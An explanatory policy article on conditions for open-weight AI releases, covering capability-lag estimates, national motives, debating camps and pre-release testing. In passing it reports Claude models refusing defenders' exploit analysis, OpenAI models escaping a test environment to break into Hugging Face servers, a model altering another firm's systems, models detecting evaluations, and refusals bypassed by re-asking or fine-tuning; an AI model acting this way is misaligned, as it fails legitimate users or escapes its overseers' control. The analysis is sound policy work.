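# Conditions on open-weight AI releases that promoting governments could accept

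## What an open-weight release is and why governments promote it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese: DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and GLM from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, and customers use them through an app or a paid interface (an API). China, the United States and the European Union all have stated policies that encourage open-weight releases. Published weights can't be recalled, so a government that promotes these releases but also worries about misuse has to settle its conditions beforehand.

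### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large table of numbers called weights. The program converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are random at the start of training, so the output is noise. The developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. Repeating this for trillions of fragments produces the model's abilities and accounts for much of its cost. Anyone who copies the finished weights gets those abilities without paying for the training.

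Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, on far fewer examples and at a small fraction of the price. A hospital can fine-tune a general model on its own records. Developers use fine-tuning for refusal training, a common safeguard in which the model learns from examples of declining harmful requests. As another safeguard, developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before training. Both safeguards exist only as patterns in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. Malicious fine-tuning is further training meant to remove a model's safeguards or increase its harmful capabilities.

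Companies with closed models have a second set of protections outside the weights. They monitor use, run classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

### What publication takes away

Those outer protections work only while users reach the model through the developer. The developer can monitor only the requests that arrive at its servers, and a copy on a private machine sends none. It can ban users by closing their accounts, but nobody needs an account to run a downloaded copy. A fix to a closed model reaches every user at once, whereas a developer that finds a flaw in published weights can only post a better version beside the old one and hope that people switch. It cannot recall the old version because nobody has a list of the machines that hold copies.

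The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that after release "these options are lost permanently". Refusal training remains, but it did little to stop AISI's testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

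Chinese specialists see the same problem. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, said at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May that once people have modified the files and passed them along, neither developer nor regulator can see where the files went.

The need for expensive hardware only weakly limits who can misuse open models. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. The most capable models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity, but a user can rent that equipment or pay one of the many companies that host open models. AISI ran its tests on third-party hosts. At the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack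 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models of comparable skill.

The permanence of an open-weight release appeals to ordinary users because a provider can't alter or retire a model they have come to depend on. AISI's researchers count this among the benefits of open weights, along with letting users keep private data on their own premises and making possible some kinds of safety research that require access to the weights.

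### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, requires AI developers to release code and a description of the training data as well as the weights, under a licence that does not restrict who may use the model or for what. Very few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the required description of the data. Some licences also fall short. According to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

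Mozilla cites Switzerland as an example of full openness. A public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Politicians, including Xi Jinping, often use "open source" loosely for all degrees of openness, and most policy texts now use it mainly to mean the weights. An attacker needs only the weights to misuse a model, but an outside researcher also needs the data and training code to check whether the developer really filtered its data.

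### Four conditions on release

Governments and researchers have proposed four main commitments that apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure how much the model could help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. In a test of tamper resistance, they fine-tune the model as an attacker would and record how much effort it takes to undo the safeguards. A capability ceiling is a level of dangerous capability above which the developer does not publish the weights. Under staged release, the developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last.

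All of these conditions take up a developer's time or, in the case of the ceiling, prevent the release. How much there is to gain depends on what open models can do.

### How capable open models are

Open models are usually measured by how far they lag behind closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. To measure the lag, AISI gives open and closed models the same tests, finds the closed model whose results an open one matches, and counts the months between their release dates.

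It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from work a technically minded novice could do to work for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into and work through on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months.

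"Four to seven" is the spread between two kinds of test for much the same model, not a margin of error. AISI regards the range result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The ranges also lack active defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

A model that is only months behind can still be much less skilled. In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also asked for working attacks on 41 real flaws in the engine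 that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

That distance has since shrunk. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that Kimi's next version, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new and better-defended ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" while openly available models have become more skilled.

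Other groups reach similar estimates with other methods. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, which also has a cyber version. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model on the cyber version in October, GLM-5.3, scored between closed models from March and April, though they caution that some scores come from only a few tests. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

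| Source | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months, June to November |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
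| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI measures from one release to another, while Epoch counts back from October for its cyber figure. With Epoch's method, the gap grows every day until a better open model is released. All the estimates compare models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private.

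Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Someone using a closed model of similar skill would be monitored and could be banned. This is why AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. For a few months, defenders can use the better closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before the same capability is available without those protections.

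### Why China promotes open weights

China's government has several reasons, and they don't all pull the same way when someone proposes a restriction.

Most accounts of why governments promote open-weight releases start with computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only five percent of America's computing power, which he reckoned put it two years behind. In 2025, AI spending by America's four biggest technology companies reached at least $350 billion, against less than $40 billion for the comparable Chinese firms. Cheung and Wang argue that a country in that position compensates by publishing its models and letting developers around the world improve them.

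Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model once they have its files. Sharma notes that eight of these companies had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day of its release in spring 2026. The hope is to reduce AI developers' dependence on Nvidia, whose software most of them use, but that dependence remains strong. Moving a Chinese model onto American chips still takes only days, so the models do not yet tie anyone to Chinese hardware.

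Another reason to promote open-weight releases is influence in developing countries. The AI governance action plan that China released in July 2025 describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, says that countries that build on Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards and norms that accompany them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

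The remaining motive is fear of losing access to foreign models. A ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose the service at any moment. If it has the weights, it can run the model offline, even on classified material. This is a strong argument for having the weights but a weaker one for publishing them, since a Chinese developer could give a model privately to Chinese ministries. A capability ceiling on open releases would therefore leave this interest mostly intact, but it would directly weaken the campaign for influence abroad, which depends on impressive models that anyone can get.

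The Chinese government encourages companies to release open models but doesn't require it, so companies also weigh their own interests. A product director at Zhipu said his firm has to be open to enter the American market because customers there won't accept a Chinese API. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its strongest models.

The most authoritative recent statement came from China's president, Xi Jinping, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he said countries should use the moment "to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Turning to security, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and later said governments must "constantly refine measures to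 forestall loss of control".

It is hard to read the open-source line as a decision to press on regardless, though some listeners did. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, notes that China's 2023 governance initiative had a very similar line, and says he would have expected a warmer endorsement if the leadership were fully set on this course. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the wording to a 2017 national plan, which predates today's kind of language model. He thinks Beijing wants both development and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

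Sheehan explains that Chinese officials have used the word "control" for state control over technology, for the control of industrial systems, and for the worry that humans may lose control of AI. This ambiguity may be useful to anyone proposing conditions, because testing before release fits all three meanings. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Beijing is also reportedly considering export controls on its most advanced weights.

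### Why the United States does

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 sets out the American position in a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The section argues that open models help at home because startups can build on them without depending on a supplier, organisations with sensitive data can keep it in-house, and academics need weights for rigorous experiments. In a passage reproduced by the newsletter Interconnects, the administration also calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and says that such models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". Developers still choose whether to release a given model.

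The competitor is China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) presents the open-model policy as an attempt to reverse the spread of Qwen and DeepSeek, which research and business in many countries already rely on. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the same plan orders a federal agency to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives. The plan has not reversed that spread. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in early December 2026, nearly three months further behind than Kimi.

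The US government therefore mainly wants to promote American open models. In the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the administration reportedly considered sanctions on Moonshot and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions, and by September, according to Mozilla, the government had debated a ban and decided against it. A condition that delayed Ergo but left Kimi free to download would defeat the purpose of the policy. A condition that Chinese developers also had to meet would be much easier to accept, and the existing US framework for testing models could help implement it.

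### Why Europe and smaller states do

European governments are in a different position because most of the models their citizens use come from abroad. The recitals to the European Union's 2024 AI Act list research, innovation and economic growth as the benefits of freely licensed models. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the European Commission added sovereignty as a reason and favoured European suppliers for the public sector, with an emphasis on open-source systems.

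Sovereignty matters even more to countries that have no leading laboratory. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Officials in Malaysia, Sharma writes, have described Chinese open models as "something you can control". She thinks this control covers only one layer of an AI system. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Even a country that keeps its downloaded weights indefinitely still depends on someone else for the next version.

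That dependence affects which conditions such governments could accept. A few weeks of testing before each release would do them little harm, and might spare them tests they can't afford to run themselves. A ceiling on how capable open models can be would be harder to accept, because the strongest models would then be available only on a foreign company's terms, which is the situation these governments turned to open weights to escape.

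## Three views of what open releases should have to satisfy

Few people in the 2026 debate want to ban open weights altogether, but participants disagree about how much a developer should have to do before publishing them. One camp thinks there should be no obligations specific to open models. A smaller camp would keep weights closed above some level of capability, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. A third would allow a release once the developer has met certain conditions. Some companies hold positions that combine more than one of these views.

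### No special obligations

The best-known case for leaving open models alone is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, dated 24 July and hosted by Microsoft. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, signed a few days later. As Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was then the only big closed-model company that hadn't signed.

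Much of the letter makes the same economic case as the White House's action plan. The signatories' main safety argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They add that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults, and that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure.

An incident in the same month gives them some support. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. The staff then switched to a version of GLM-5.2, which helped them reconstruct the break-in. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American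 AI leadership* (2026) presents this as a security disadvantage of closed models. The case shows that refusals can hamper defenders. It is weaker evidence that defenders need published weights, since a closed-model company could give trusted investigators a version that refuses less.

The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control of them on release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they don't mention biological weapons.

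They don't say whether developers should have to run, or pass, a test before a release. They praise evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as things that openness lets other people do, and they want government to invest in shared evaluation tools. They object to "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice would often mean waiting for some damage.

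Signing therefore commits a company to very little. OpenAI signed, and around the same time its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Washington that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the remarks in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026).

The most careful argument for leaving open models alone is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or last year's model, holding back this year's model prevents nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists as six steps. The analyst specifies a threat, such as a novice writing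 malware, then establishes how much of it exists without open models and how well current defences cope with it. The analyst then presents evidence of what the published weights add, judges how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues looked at cyberattacks, bioweapons and other kinds of misuse in this way, they found too little research to determine how much risk open models add. The marginal risk was low in some cases, but researchers had mostly not measured it, so the findings don't show that the risk is small overall. The analysis also dates from March 2024, when models were far less capable. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

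The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. Kimi K3 was a clear advance over the open models that people could already download, getting well beyond GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated corporate network. A week after it appeared, a columnist at Semafor argued that it posed no national security risk because it "doesn't hold a candle to the top AI models" at finding security flaws. That is right about closed models, but an attacker who fears monitoring and account bans will care more about how it compares with other open models.

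A series of releases can also make open models much more capable even if no single release adds much, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological know-how. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release added little. But the best models on that test, including open ones, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, accordingly treats low marginal risk as important but not enough in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

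Another argument is that obligations fall hardest on small developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls this regulatory capture, since rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything. Sriram Krishnan, who left the White House in July, objected to any central agency that would require developers to hire lawyers before releasing a model. The objection is strong against duties that cover every model but much weaker against a test for the few most capable ones, because their developers have already spent enormous sums on training.

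Finally, rivals may publish anyway. Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), recounts that in June the US Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about cyberattacks, and a day later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2. Dalton asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily. The one-day gap makes his point look stronger than it is, because open models took about five months to equal Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. That is a short time, but it may be enough to fix a lot of software.

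People in this camp have an alternative to obligations before release. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, recommends relying on the firms that provide access to models, which are often best placed to notice and stop abuse. That could work for the many users who rent an open model from a hosting company, but it wouldn't cover anyone running a private copy.

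### Closed weights above a line

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took the opposite view earlier in the debate. The Logic quotes him comparing the release of large models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American electronics chain.

On this view, the evidence for publishing a model should be stronger than the evidence for waiting. A developer that wrongly holds back a safe model loses some time and goodwill but can publish it later, whereas nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is published. Modified copies make publishing a dangerous model an even worse mistake. Hugging Face already carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models, with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

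Mowshowitz is among the bluntest defenders of this position in 2026. One of his headings reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. His example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July to require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Developers can't shut down a model once its weights are published, and the bill exempts such models. Mowshowitz supports the bill anyway, but he regards the exemption as special treatment for models that are unsafe because they can't be shut down.

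The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written in mid-2025, that publishing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large number of deaths. He estimates that Covid killed about 30 million people and that such models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total requires an increase closer to 0.3 points, or some deaths from other kinds of attack. He calls the estimate very uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, more than he thinks open weights add to the economy.

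Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. He reasoned that researchers outside the big companies need weights to study how to keep far more powerful systems under control, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. He would set the limit higher, at models that can greatly speed up AI research or sustain and copy themselves without help. One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, restricting the largest models would hinder that research little, and Greenblatt's own reasoning would support a lower limit.

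He also advised people who worry most about takeover not to campaign to stop releases at the level he analysed. That reluctance is common. In August 2026, Scott Alexander asked who was leading the opposition to open weights and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it" (*Open Questions On Open Weights*, Astral Codex Ten). He writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral.

Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait for the first serious incident than put political effort into a ban now. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact once one has started, so early action is worthwhile only if waiting for the first incident would be too late. That could be the case with a hostile superintelligence, which might give no warning. But he thinks criminals with open models would probably cause a smaller incident first, such as a few billion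 dollars of hacking damage or an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and the government would then step in.

The main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attempt between the point where AI makes an attacker twice as effective and the point where it makes one a thousand times as effective. Another difficulty matters more for open models than for closed ones. After the first incident, the weights that made it possible would still be in circulation, along with every other open model already published, so a ban at that point would protect people only from later models.

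### Release on conditions

When Anthropic refused to sign the industry letter, some people accused it of wanting a ban. In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

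Amodei instead wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber and biological risks and for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. He welcomes industry proposals that would apply such tests regardless of a model's country of origin and exempt less capable models from startups and universities. He thinks testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk. He agrees with much of the letter but disputes its claim about defenders. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

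The statement does not specify what happens to a model that fails the tests. Amodei had already written in June that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). If government had that power, the same tests would permanently block open models more often than closed ones. A company whose closed model fails can add monitoring and filters on its servers and try again, but an open model has only the safeguards in its weights.

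In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw whatever makes open-weight models useful. Alexander observed that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, and that Anthropic's statement seemed to leave readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Anthropic publishes no open models and would gain from fewer competitors, which is a reason to have someone else set the threshold and run the tests.

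MacCarthy (2026) reaches a similar position in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, without that commercial interest. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objected in August that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently left out open ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a contractor's misconfiguration let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense for a company to escape rigorous testing of a model because it has decided to give the model away.

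Opponents often reply that testing an open model's safeguards is futile because anyone can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy himself recounts how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. He doesn't report whether the answer would have worked. He responds to the objection that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training a copy on its outputs, and that weak safeguards are still worth having. But people who fine-tune a closed model usually do so through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch and refuse. A better answer would be to test the open model with its safeguards already removed, since that is the version an attacker would use.

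MacCarthy accepts that a review must be backed by a ban on models that fail it, and he thinks American law could reach the big hosting platforms even if some copies circulated elsewhere. For developers and customers abroad, he would rely on cooperation with China.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes the fullest scheme of conditions. It would match each model's openness to how safe its developer can show it to be. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers could argue that a model is safe through a safety case, a structured document that combines precise claims about the model with the evidence for them. Most models would stay fully open. Developers could share models that exceed the thresholds but are valuable to science with vetted researchers, as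 medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive records. A model that nobody can release safely "must not be released at all".

This scheme also ends in a ceiling, since Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that advancing capabilities may eventually push some models beyond any safe tier. They differ most from the industry letter on the burden of proof. They want credible evidence that a developer can contain the risks before it publishes a model, while the letter's signatories want evidence of harm before anyone restricts publication. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence to be thin, which usually means that the side with the burden of proof loses.

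They also give an example of how, without common standards, one company can guard its model while another gives away a model of similar general ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological and similar weapons. The same month DeepSeek updated its open R1 model, which later outscored Opus 4 on a general index of capability. The index didn't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous.

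A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, uses conditions to get more open releases. American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that laboratories claiming this protection, known as a "safe harbor," commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

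The three argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. A schedule would fix that, and competition among hosting companies would push prices down towards the cost of computing. This would appeal to a promoting government because testing would come with a larger supply of domestic models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) similarly wants safer American open models to be a national priority. But the trade binds only companies that want the antitrust protection, so it gives Moonshot or DeepSeek no reason to test anything. A fixed schedule would also put some pressure on evaluators to pass each model on time.

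### What would make a condition acceptable

A promoting government would judge these proposals partly by whether they undermine its reasons for promoting open weights. The four questions below are this reference's own test, inferred from those reasons; no government has published such a list.

*Does the condition spare most releases?* Governments want hospitals, startups and ministries to use open models, and China also wants them used across the developing world. These uses depend on a large and varied supply of models. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and the largest of the ten most downloaded had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of companies working at the frontier at roughly five. A condition that applied only above a high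 level of capability would therefore affect very few developers.

The number of open models covered might not stay small. As open models improve, more of them reach any fixed level of capability every year. A government could raise the level to keep the number down, but if models at the old level are dangerous, raising it removes the protection against them.

*Does it leave domestic developers on equal terms with foreign ones?* The American and Chinese governments each want their own country's models to spread. An August article in Just Security said the US administration favours open models "so long as they are provided by U.S. companies". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios noted that the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition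 of entry to the American market for every model, which would put developers on equal terms inside the United States. Only a matching rule in China would do the same in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where an American developer waiting for its test results might otherwise compete with a Chinese one that had no test to take.

The content of the tests also matters. Another article in Just Security proposes a single American standard for open and closed, domestic and foreign models, which would measure resistance to manipulation, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. It says no Chinese model would come close to passing. Beijing would have good reason to treat such a standard as a trade barrier. Tests limited to biological and cyber attacks would be easier for both governments to adopt, since both have reason to fear them.

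*Can the state run it without giving a rival access?* China promotes open weights partly to escape dependence on foreigners, and the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. Neither government is therefore likely to let the other's laboratories hold unpublished weights from its own developers. Test materials are sensitive too, because a good set of questions about pathogens reveals what a country's experts consider dangerous. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with national security agencies, use classified information in tests, and pass only general guidance to other countries. An arrangement in which each state tests its own developers by an agreed method would fit that model, but a single international inspectorate would not.

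How much access a tester needs depends on the test. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills while Moonshot was offering it only as a service. Measuring tamper resistance requires retraining the model, so testers need the weights or something close to them. If a model is about to be released anyway, early access gives a rival only a short head start. Early access is harder to accept when a model fails the tests and remains unpublished, because the tester then has a model that others can't get.

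*Is it quick and finite?* Krishnan warned in an interview that holding back advanced AI tools for several weeks "would probably be bad for American innovation" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #176 Part 2*, 2026). Delays hurt open models because they compete partly on how closely they follow the frontier. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was 64 days. A 30-day review that started once the model was otherwise ready would have increased it to 94.

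Deadlines limit the delay but can allow a model to be released before testing is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI that would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The test's effectiveness would then depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If it finished late, it could still ask for changes to a closed model, but open weights could not be recalled once released.

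A "finite" duty ends when the developer releases the weights. A developer can finish a set of tests before then, but it can't keep monitoring copies it has no way to find or switch them off in an emergency, so a rule that requires either effectively bans open releases.

### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values. Despite his doubts, Alexander thinks open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and no laboratory test will settle how much that is worth. The three camps also make different predictions, some of which can be checked.

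They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer may differ by field. A company with a model good enough to find a flaw in its software before attackers do can often patch it within days, but a country facing a new virus has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. We can therefore infer little about biology from evidence that openness helps in cybersecurity, like the Hugging Face case, and a government might reasonably set conditions for one field and not the other.

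How much each release adds is still mostly unmeasured. People will keep reaching opposite conclusions as long as some compare a new model with closed systems and others compare it with the open models already available.

Much also depends on whether safeguards can survive malicious fine-tuning. If they can, conditional release would let a developer publish a very capable model that a ceiling would block, because the model would still not help a bioterrorist. Otherwise, a model with dangerous capabilities could not pass an honest test, and people who favour conditions would end up agreeing with those who want a ceiling.

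Reassuring test results are also becoming harder to trust, because models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. People who would keep weights closed worry that tests will miss a capability, because a release cannot be undone.

The camps also disagree about how much warning there will be. Alexander's advice to wait depends on small disasters happening before large ones, and on open models staying about six months behind closed ones, so that defenders have warning of each danger.

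Nobody yet knows whether countries would hold back a model because another country did. If Chinese developers publish whatever American developers withhold, a condition that binds only American developers would delay the open release of such models by a few months and lose them market share. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective and that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible, because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too.

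## What evaluation before release can show

Most schemes for conditional release begin with a dangerous-capability evaluation. A capability ceiling needs one too, because a developer has to measure a model's capabilities to know whether it is below the ceiling. Evaluation may be the easiest of the four conditions for a promoting government to accept, since a government can require a test without promising to block any release. The test's value depends on how well the testers anticipate what other people will later do with the weights.

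### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they would try to do, and which part of the work they would need help with. A novice trying to grow a known pathogen needs very different help from a criminal gang that already writes its own malware, so a score that is alarming in one case may mean little in the other. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave the attacker vague. It proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker in advance, including prior knowledge, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

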